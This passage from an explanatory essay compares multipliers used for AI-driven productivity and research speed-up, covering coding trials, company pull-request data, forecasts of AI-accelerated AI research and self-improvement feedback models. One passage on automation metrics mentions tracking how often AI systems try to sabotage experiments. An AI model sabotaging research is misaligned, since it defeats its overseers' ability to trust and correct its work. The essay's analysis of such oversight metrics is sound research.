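| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
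| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

The figures roughly agree when the speed-up is small but differ widely when it is large. The tenfold gain in value in the last row also depends on the formula, in which many pull requests can make up for a shortage of documents. If every pull request needed its own document, the developer would write equal numbers of each and the value would rise only 1.98 times.

The worst case is what METR calls a "Cadillac task", a job that nobody would have done when it took longer but that people do because AI has made it quick. METR explains in a mathematical companion to the note that many such tasks can make the apparent time savings far exceed the value gained. The ordering in the table also assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly. The developers in the 2025 trial did not know this, so value could fall outside the range.

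METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its own staff in January 2026. An AI model read summaries of the transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken unaided. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff spent gave multipliers from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest multiplier usually ran more than two agents at once. METR treats the multipliers as a soft upper limit on the true gain in productivity. It checked some of one staff member's pull requests and found that work the person would not have done without AI made up about 47 per cent of the estimated unaided time. If that work had no value, a measured multiplier of 4 would fall to about 2.1. The AI's estimates also typically differed from people's estimates by a factor of two or three, and were usually too high.

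### A company that set out to double its output

Company records show how much people produced, so researchers don't have to guess how long the work would otherwise have taken. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer mandated that engineering productivity double within a year through AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

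The same records support several other multipliers.

| What the multiplier compares | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| All pull requests at the company | 3.1 |
| Merged pull requests per engineer, counting months with none | 2.31 |
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 |
| Pull requests by the same developer, with company-wide changes removed | 1.46 |

The company-wide figure is the highest because the number of developers also grew. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and used other developers' output in the same months to remove changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is 1.46 at the level of AI use in April 2026. The gain grew slowly, from about 1.5 times after three months to 2 times after nine. The mandate had little direct effect and mattered mainly because it pushed people to start using AI.

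The 1.46 estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily, and productive people may use it more. Two other statistical methods, which compare AI users only with colleagues who had not yet started, put the average multiplier at 1.14 and 1.18, though the 1.18 was not statistically significant. He et al. argue that these methods wrongly attribute some of AI's growing effect to the passage of time. The gain could still be much smaller than the doubling in the headline.

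A public target also gives people a reason to split their work into more pieces. He and colleagues found little sign of this, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explained at most about a fifth of the gain. New features rose 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, but without records of where the bugs came from, nobody can tell how many fixes repaired mistakes AI had introduced.

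Merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat. Developers merged 85 per cent of pull requests, down from 91, and were no more likely to revert a change (undo it after merging). This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the review process had also changed. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. A flat merge rate is weaker evidence of quality if reviewers became more lenient, and revert rates don't capture faults that come to light slowly or make the code harder to maintain.

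He and colleagues suggest reading their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company was enthusiastic about AI, did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, one of the main tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. AI raised output by 44 per cent in newer projects, but in those begun before 2022 the gain was only about 12 per cent and not statistically significant. The weaker result in older projects fits the slowdown METR measured on old, complicated projects, although the company's developers had better tools than METR's.

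### From code to software that people use

A pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI through to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with developers from the same period who seemed not to use AI would have been unreliable, because many of those developers used it privately.

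The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. Together they raised the number of commits, the bundles of changes that developers save as they work, by 180 per cent. The effect shrank steadily between commits and releases, which are packaged versions of the software ready for use.

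| Stage of production | Multiplier with all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build. Where AI does not help with that further work, people become the bottleneck. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and the people at the next stage do no more than before, the next stage's output grows by

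(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when input from the previous stage rises by 1 per cent, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily that input can replace human effort. The estimated σ is 0.25, which makes ρ −3 and means that the input replaces effort poorly. If θ were 0.5, doubling the code would multiply the next stage's output by 1.21. Ten times as much code would multiply it by 1.26, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more. Amdahl's law similarly limits the time saved.

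Developers can respond by writing less code themselves and reviewing more, which the formula leaves out. Releases also vary in size. If AI led developers to put more features into each one, a 30 per cent rise in releases would understate the gain to users.

Usage data offer little support for a larger gain. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, and used ratings or downloads to measure how many people tried them. More new applications appeared from mid-2025, especially on Apple's and Chrome's stores, but their total use in the three months after launch did not rise on any of the four platforms. A growing share had almost no users. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover good ones. The data also omit software made for large organisations or written by companies for their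 own use, so they cannot show whether AI has produced extra value there.

The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to the gain. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but raised the quarterly output of code, measured in contributions, by only 3.6 per cent. If people had written as many functions as before and AI had added the rest, the number of functions would have risen by 41 per cent. Functions and contributions are different units, but the gap suggests that AI mostly wrote code that people would otherwise have written themselves. AI laboratories also publish figures for how much more code their staff produce, but METR (2026) treats code as only one input to the laboratories' research.

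### What developers say about their own speed

Self-reports give higher multipliers than most experiments. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about value instead, in three different ways, the median multipliers were between 1.4 and 2. One would expect speed estimates to exceed value estimates if people were counting time saved on tasks they would not otherwise have done.

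Even the lower answers may be too high. The median respondent estimated in retrospect that the multiplier on value was 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that experienced developers worked at 0.84 times their usual speed. Both figures could be right, since the two groups did different work and one figure measures value while the other measures speed. But seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample probably also leans towards enthusiasts, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

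The error found in the trial is too weak a basis for correcting the survey. Developers in the trial believed that AI had multiplied their speed by 1.25 when the true figure was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's figure of 3 by 1.5 would give 2, but the trial had only 16 developers, using early-2025 tools, and a different group a year later may be wrong by a different amount. People who know about the error may also adjust for it. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, and METR leans towards the view that their answers were more accurate.

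Experiments are still the best way to find out whether AI makes a particular task faster, because they do not depend on anyone's estimate of how long the task would take without it. They provide little evidence about tasks that people refuse to do without AI, which may be the tasks where it helps most. Surveys can cover those tasks, and if the same people answer every year, researchers can compare their forecasts with their later reports. The median respondent expected a multiplier on value of 2.5 by March 2027. A rise in the reported multiplier would show that AI feels more useful to respondents, but it would be evidence of a real gain only if their errors stayed about the same.

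METR also asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools, and the median answer was 29 per cent of a month's salary. It considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work and the question was hypothetical. For a future survey, it suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month to give them a reason to answer carefully.

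## Research speed-up multipliers in forecasts of AI progress

AI companies use AI to write code and run experiments, so AI may be speeding up its own improvement. Forecasters express this effect as a research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a field advances with AI help than without it. They usually estimate how much AI adds to researchers' work, then put the total into a growth model that relates research effort to the rate of discovery. A large gain in coding speed can produce a much smaller gain in progress, and how much smaller depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

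### Weeks of progress with and without AI

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines an "AI R&D progress multiplier" for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The multiplier compares how fast a leading AI company improves its algorithms with how fast it would improve them if it couldn't use any AI made after 2024 for that work. The company adds little hardware in either case, so progress means getting more capability from the same computing power. If the company makes as much progress in one week with newer AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5.

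A multiplier of 5 can produce much more than a fivefold gain. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year without AI. After five years they would be 3⁵ = 243 times as efficient, and a company with a multiplier of 5 would get there in one year. METR (2025) asked forecasters about a "3X acceleration" in the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, tripling the growth rate makes it grow a thousandfold a year. The median expert gave a 3X acceleration a 20 per cent chance by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8 per cent. New hardware could contribute to METR's acceleration but not to the AI 2027 multiplier.

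Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a multiplier to each of four milestones. They also estimate how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or more hardware.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Median time to the next milestone without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (plus a 15% chance of no gap at all) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
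| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – |

Kokotajlo and Lifland make their forecast by dividing the estimated human research time by the speed-up multiplier. Nineteen years of human research would take about nine months at a multiplier of 25 and four weeks at 250. Their simulation raises the multiplier gradually from 25 to 250, and their median dates for these milestones are about four months apart. The inputs are much less certain than the dates suggest. Their 80 per cent interval for the nineteen years is 2.3 to 380 years, and they say that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

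The first multiplier, 5, is already far below the roughly hundredfold speed-up in coding that Kokotajlo and Lifland guess a superhuman coder would bring. They define a superhuman coder as one that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, when the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. Research would speed up less than coding because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold speed-up in coding would make research five times as fast only if coding had taken up about 81 per cent of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland also count other benefits, such as being able to set priorities more flexibly among projects.

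### Why forecasters subtract one from uplift

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now tries to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) based the date on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* suggests that a solid trend in coding uplift, the multiplier on the speed of software engineers at AI companies, would be much better evidence. A later update in 2026 added a method based on such a trend.

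The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only what AI adds. The table starts at an uplift of 1.25 and compares doubling the added part every five months with doubling the whole multiplier.

| Months | Uplift minus one | Uplift | Uplift if the whole multiplier doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
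| 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 15 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 20 |

Extrapolating backwards shows why the subtraction makes sense. If uplift is 2 today and only the part above 1 doubles every five months, uplift was 1.5 five months ago and 1.25 ten months ago, and it gets closer to 1 the further back one goes. If the whole multiplier doubles instead, uplift was 1 five months ago and 0.5 ten months ago, which would mean that AI made engineers work at half their normal speed.

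Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The next table keeps the target of 20 and varies the other two numbers.

| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Months to reach 20, doubling every 5 months | Months to reach 20, doubling every 3.5 months |
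|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's experiment, which METR thinks is biased downwards | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same experiment | 33 | 23 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 | 9 |

An engineer with an uplift of 1.2 is only 15 per cent faster than one with an uplift of 1.04, but the difference moves the forecast by almost a year. The target uplift matters less. Requiring an uplift of 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's forecast.

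The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another about seven months later. The uplift above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to about 3.5 months because the second model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two surveys also differed slightly, since the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean.

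The AI Futures Project accepts that staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this would not explain the trend unless the exaggeration had grown. That is true if people overstate the added part (the uplift minus 1) by a constant proportion. If they overstate their whole speed by a constant proportion, the doubling time changes. Dividing both answers by 1.2 gives uplifts of 1.04 and 3.33, and the added part then rises 56-fold and doubles every five weeks. Dividing by 1.5, roughly the error in METR's 2025 trial, puts the first uplift below 1, so the added part starts out negative and has no doubling time. Estimates close to 1 are therefore a poor starting point for a trend line.

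The project also extrapolates from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat reassuring, but he used his own guesses for the parameters of all three. The forecasters acknowledge in the update that they may have unconsciously chosen values that fitted their existing views. Their comparison of events with the AI 2027 scenario provides a partial check, and they judge that events have moved at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

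### From more research labour to faster progress

Extra labour does not speed up discovery in equal proportion. Many forecasters describe the relationship with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of new ideas = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the amount of research labour, *A* is the existing stock of ideas or level of technology, and δ is how productive researchers are. Ord (2026) explains the two exponents in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. λ is at most 1 and accounts for "stepping on toes", because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. β is above 0 and accounts for "fishing out", because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

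To find the progress multiplier, compare two research fields with the same technology, one of which has *m* times as much labour. Dividing one rate by the other cancels δ and *A*:

progress multiplier = (*mL*)^λ / *L*^λ = *m*^λ

If λ is 0.5, ten times the labour gives √10, or about 3.2, times the progress. A hundred times the labour gives ten times the progress, and doubling the pace takes four times the labour. If λ is 0.8, ten times the labour gives 6.3 times the progress.

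The fishing-out effect cancels out of the ratio but still limits how much progress the field makes. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and β is 1, so that research without AI adds the same amount to *A* every year, and suppose that amount is 1. With a multiplier of 3.2, *A* reaches 4.2 after one year. If research without AI instead doubled *A* every year, the same multiplier would bring *A* to 9.2. One year with AI achieves as much as 3.2 years without it in both cases, but *A* grows less in the first because ideas are getting harder to find.

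Coding uplift must be converted into a multiplier on the whole job, using Amdahl's law, before it goes into the equation. For METR's engineer who wrote pull requests twice as fast, that multiplier is 1.33, which makes progress only 1.15 times as fast when λ is 0.5. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, cited by the AI Futures Project, needs no conversion because it puts uplift at 1.7 for all AI research labour. With the same λ, the progress multiplier is 1.3.

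The equation also gives the same increase in labour whether there are ten times as many researchers or the same number working ten times as fast. Faster researchers may lose less to duplication, since each can see the result of one idea before starting on the next. If so, a single λ underestimates the gain from speed or overestimates the gain from numbers. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, thinks limits on parallel work matter even after full automation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites his July 2026 report, whose title suggests that these limits could delay a technological singularity.

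### How much computing power limits research

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. If AI supplied ten times as much research labour but the company had no more chips, many of the new AI researchers would have to wait to run their experiments.

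The severity of this bottleneck depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, this time between labour and experiments. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research costs, which is about the share that one estimate gives to salaries in the cost of training leading models. With compute fixed and labour multiplied by *m*, the formula that Demirer and colleagues applied to software multiplies research effort by

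(⅓*m*^ρ + ⅔)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *m*^(1/3).

| Increase in labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 times | 1.5 | 4.6 | 16 |
| 1,000 times | 1.5 | 10 | 126 |

If labour is a poor substitute for experiments (σ = 0.5), adding labour can never raise research effort by more than half. The AI 2027 multiplier of 5 would then be impossible on fixed hardware, let alone a multiplier of 2,000. If labour is a good substitute (σ = 2), a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort 126-fold. The three columns hardly differ for small increases, so we may not be able to tell from experience with today's AI which column is right.

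Nobody has settled the value of σ. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though they recognise this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

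The table leaves out better judgement, which could loosen the limit because someone who picks more informative experiments learns more from the same number of chips. The AI Futures Project models this separately as "research taste", and its forecasters estimate that the best human taste is worth about four times as much as the median researcher's. AI with superhuman taste might therefore achieve more on fixed hardware than a larger number of ordinary researchers could. This is a reason to doubt the lowest figures in the table, but the size of the benefit is mostly guesswork.

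Computing power may limit progress in a second way, because some algorithms only help much in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing without more compute. Gundlach and co-authors found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales. However, companies may have found such algorithms because they were expanding their computing power and had little reason to look for others. If the expansion stopped, they might look for improvements that worked without it.

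### Efficiency in place of intelligence

To use Jones's equation for AI, forecasters have to decide what *A* measures. Intelligence is an awkward choice because the equation needs a quantity with a true zero. Ord explains how Davidson and co-authors (2026) avoid the problem. They model AI that can already do research as well as a person, and let *A* stand for its computational efficiency, or how much research labour each unit of compute provides. Then

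AI research labour = compute × *A*

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. Putting this labour into Jones's equation gives

rate of improvement = δ × compute^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

The extra λ in the exponent represents the feedback in which better algorithms provide more AI researchers, who find more improvements to the algorithms. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the exponent is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency raises its percentage growth rate by about 15 per cent. If β is 0.8, the exponent is 0.7, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 19 per cent. Growth therefore accelerates when the exponent is above 1, and *A* becomes infinite in finite time in the equation, though not necessarily in practice.

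Ord says this model describes an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion, because the amount of research labour grows without any researcher becoming more intelligent. Similarly, the members of Hutter's simulated society think faster but no better. Ord treats the model as a kind of lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. Until someone models that directly, a forecast that *A* will rise a millionfold means that the same chips will supply a million times as much research labour.

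Even as a forecast of labour, the model depends on λ staying the same as the workforce grows. Economists have observed research fields doubling in size, but not growing a millionfold through copies of a single mind. Copies trained on the same material might tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ, but they might also coordinate more easily than people, which would raise it.

### How much research Claude leads

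Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speed-up requires evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic has published several internal figures, only some of which concern speed.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research capability is a sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress that is attributable to AI. The threshold requires the acceleration to be both sustained and attributable to AI because a company can double its pace for a while by buying more chips or finding one good idea. Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. If the pace of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power λ, λ is 0.5, and nothing else limits research, reaching the threshold would take the equivalent of four times the research labour.

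Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

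Four imaginary laboratories illustrate that share and speed are different quantities. The table gives the share of time that each kind of work took before AI.

| What AI does | Share of work AI leads | Speed of the whole laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes 26% of the work instantly | 26% | 1.35 |
| Does 26% of the work twice as fast as people | 26% | 1.15 |
| Does 26% of the work at the same speed as people | 26% | 1.00 |
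| Leads nothing, but helps people do everything twice as fast | 0% | 2.00 |

The first three laboratories would have the same score on an index of work led by AI, and the fastest would score zero. Even if all of Claude's 26 per cent were extra work, Anthropic would do only 1.35 times as much work as it would without Claude, and with λ at 0.5 its research would advance 1.16 times as fast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that growing AI participation does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

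The index has its own measurement problems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built it from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so changes in how they rate could look like changes in automation. The levels are also ordinal. At least 64 per cent of the work was at AL3, just below "leads", so a small improvement in AI, or slightly more generous ratings, could move a large share into "leads". The rise from less than 1 per cent is still meaningful, but it does not show that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold.

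Anthropic also counted about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. This count is closer to the *L* in Jones's equation, but it does not measure how much of a researcher's work each agent does, because an agent that watches a training run counts the same as one that designs a new experiment.

### Metrics that would help estimate the multiplier

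*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research, and with what effects. Some concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. Others would help estimate a progress multiplier, though each would leave part of it unknown.

| Metric | What it measures | What a progress multiplier would still need |
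|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing people, AI and the two together | Performance on set research tasks | The importance of those tasks in real research |
| Surveys of staff | Reported gains in productivity | A check on people's estimates |
| Researchers' time, tracked by software | Hours spent on each activity | The output of those hours |
| Distribution of compute | Share used for running AI workers, experiments or training | The value of each use |
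| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance | The fall that would have happened without AI |

Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring the speed-up multiplier because it measures progress directly. If a company's algorithms had been improving threefold a year and began improving ninefold, the pace would have doubled, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. But if the company had also hired more researchers and bought more chips, the figures would not show how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Trials can isolate the effect of AI, but only on short tasks. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics together.

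A large growth ratio can also describe a small amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The statement gives only the ratio, so the share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

Companies have begun to publish some of these measurements. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that OpenAI has reported on productivity, the pace of experiments, the use of coding agents and how often people had to intervene in tasks of different lengths. It adds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed values of these metrics that would trigger limits on automation. Chan and colleagues do not propose definite values either.

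### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI progress could now accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They follow an improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

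return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. They estimate the three terms as follows.

- The return to research is about 1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so efficiency has risen in proportion to effort.
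- The gain in capability from algorithms is about 6.5. At that rate, a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds about 15 ECI points.
- The gain in research effort from capability is unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort for each ECI point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

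To see how close the real figure might be to the required 15 per cent per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift, which works out at about 9 per cent per point. Reaching 15 per cent would have required roughly a tenfold uplift, and they think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening.

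The calculation avoids the usual problem with ratios of ability because it uses only differences in ECI. If Epoch doubled every ECI score, the same improvement in algorithms would add 13 points instead of 6.5, but the gain in research effort per point would halve, so the product of the two would stay the same.

It is more sensitive to how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate but use only the threefold one. The table substitutes the other estimates and keeps everything else the same.

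| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training (pretraining) of small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of leading models | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent per point would be enough for progress to be sustaining its own acceleration already. But the 9 per cent measures engineers' speed, and Cunningham and colleagues note that research output rises by less because research also needs other inputs. If labour contributes a third of research effort, as in the earlier compute example, a fourfold uplift multiplies effort by only 1.6, or 3 per cent per point. That is below every threshold in the table, so their conclusion is more secure than it appears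 from the last row.

A self-sustaining acceleration could also be temporary or narrow. If two processes each use half of a system's compute and AI can improve only one of them, even cutting that one's compute use to zero would only double the system's efficiency. AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to come first in fields where results are easy to check, such as mathematics and software.

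An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts help to illustrate. The project assumes that the ECI rises by 15 points a year, or a little over six points every five months. If uplift minus one doubles every five months, uplift grows by about 7 per cent per ECI point as it goes from 2 to 3. The percentage rises as uplift grows, because subtracting one makes less difference, but it never exceeds about 12 per cent. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would eventually pass 15 per cent. Both results treat coding speed as research effort, so they probably overstate the feedback.

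## Why the multipliers cannot be converted into one another

Kurzweil's multiplier of a billion, an IQ gain of 11.5 points and a developer's multiplier of 1.46 are all used to describe amplified human thinking, but no formula converts one into another. The table shows what each main figure measures.

| Source | Quantity counted | Baseline | Whose capacity | Period | Scale | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
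| Kurzweil, 2005 | Calculations per second by one year's new machines | All human brains | Civilisation | 2045 | Ratio | 1 billion |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Computing power joined to a mind | One biological brain | One person | By 2045 | Ratio | Millions |
| Shulman and Bostrom | IQ points | An average embryo of the same parents | One child | One generation | Interval at best | +11.5 points |
| Repantis and colleagues | Memory score on methylphenidate | Placebo | One person | Length of a trial | Standard deviations | 1.4 |
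| Fulbright | Machine's cognitive work | Person's work on the same task | A pair | One task | Ratio, in principle | 0 upwards |
| Masum and colleagues | Benefit of a tool | Cost of making it | A tool | Life of the tool | Ratio | 100 for a one-hour script that saves 100 hours |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Task performance | Person alone | Person with AI | One experiment | Standard deviations | 0.64 |
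| Vaccaro and colleagues | Task performance | Better of person and AI | Person with AI | One experiment | Standard deviations | −0.23 |
| Becker and colleagues | Speed on coding jobs | Same developers without AI | One developer | Early 2025 | Ratio | 0.84 |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests a month | Same developer before AI | One developer | April 2026 | Ratio | 1.46 |
| METR survey | Reported value of work | Respondent's guess at work without AI | One worker | Early 2026 | Guessed ratio | 1.4 to 2 |
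| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Progress in algorithms | Same company without AI made after 2024 | A company | When a superhuman coder arrives | Ratio | 5 |
| Jones's equation, λ = 0.5 | New ideas | Same field with a tenth of the labour | A field | Any | Ratio | 3.2 |

No two rows have both the same quantity and the same baseline, so sorting the last column by size would not rank the technologies. For example, the 1.4 for methylphenidate cannot be compared directly with the 1.46 for pull requests, because the first is a number of standard deviations and the second is a ratio.

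Fulbright thought for many years that a single metric could describe all thinking, but later concluded that it would take a family of metrics. He imagines two data sets that are equally hard to learn, one about pizza toppings and the other about patients' types of cancer. A measure of complexity gives both the same value, although the cancer data matters far more.

### The same improvement on different measures

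An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge even when everyone agrees on the facts. A researcher spends 60 of every 100 working hours on tasks that AI then makes three times faster. Her other tasks still take 40 hours. The share of her results that are wrong falls from 10 to 5 per cent.

| Measure | Multiplier | Calculation and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the affected tasks | 3 | Given |
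| Speed on the whole job | 1.67 | She does the same tasks as before, in 20 + 40 = 60 hours instead of 100 |
| Value produced in the same hours | 1.67 to 3 | She fills the saved time with more work, whose value depends on how well one task can replace another |
| Fulbright's augmentation factor | 0.67 | Work is proportional to unaided hours, and AI does two-thirds of it on the affected tasks: 40/60 |
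| Accuracy | 1.06 | 95/90 |
| Errors per result | 0.5 | 5/10 |
| Odds of being right | 2.1 | (95/5) / (90/10) |
| Correct results per hour | 1.76 | Results come 1.67 times as fast, and wrong ones count for nothing |
| Progress of her field | 1.29 | Every researcher gains 1.67 in speed, λ is 0.5 and only labour limits research: √1.67 |
| IQ | No change | She takes the test without AI |
| Computation | 1.1 or 101 | Her brain does 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and the AI runs on a machine that does 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁷ |

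All of these figures are correct under their assumptions. A company selling the AI could advertise 3, and a sceptic could reply with 1.06.

Fulbright's factor is below 1 even though the researcher has become faster, because she still does more of the work than the AI. The factor also depends on who gets credit for the work. If the AI did everything on the affected tasks and she spent her 20 hours there checking its work, which the formula might not count, the factor would rise to 60/40, or 1.5, even though she would be no faster than before.

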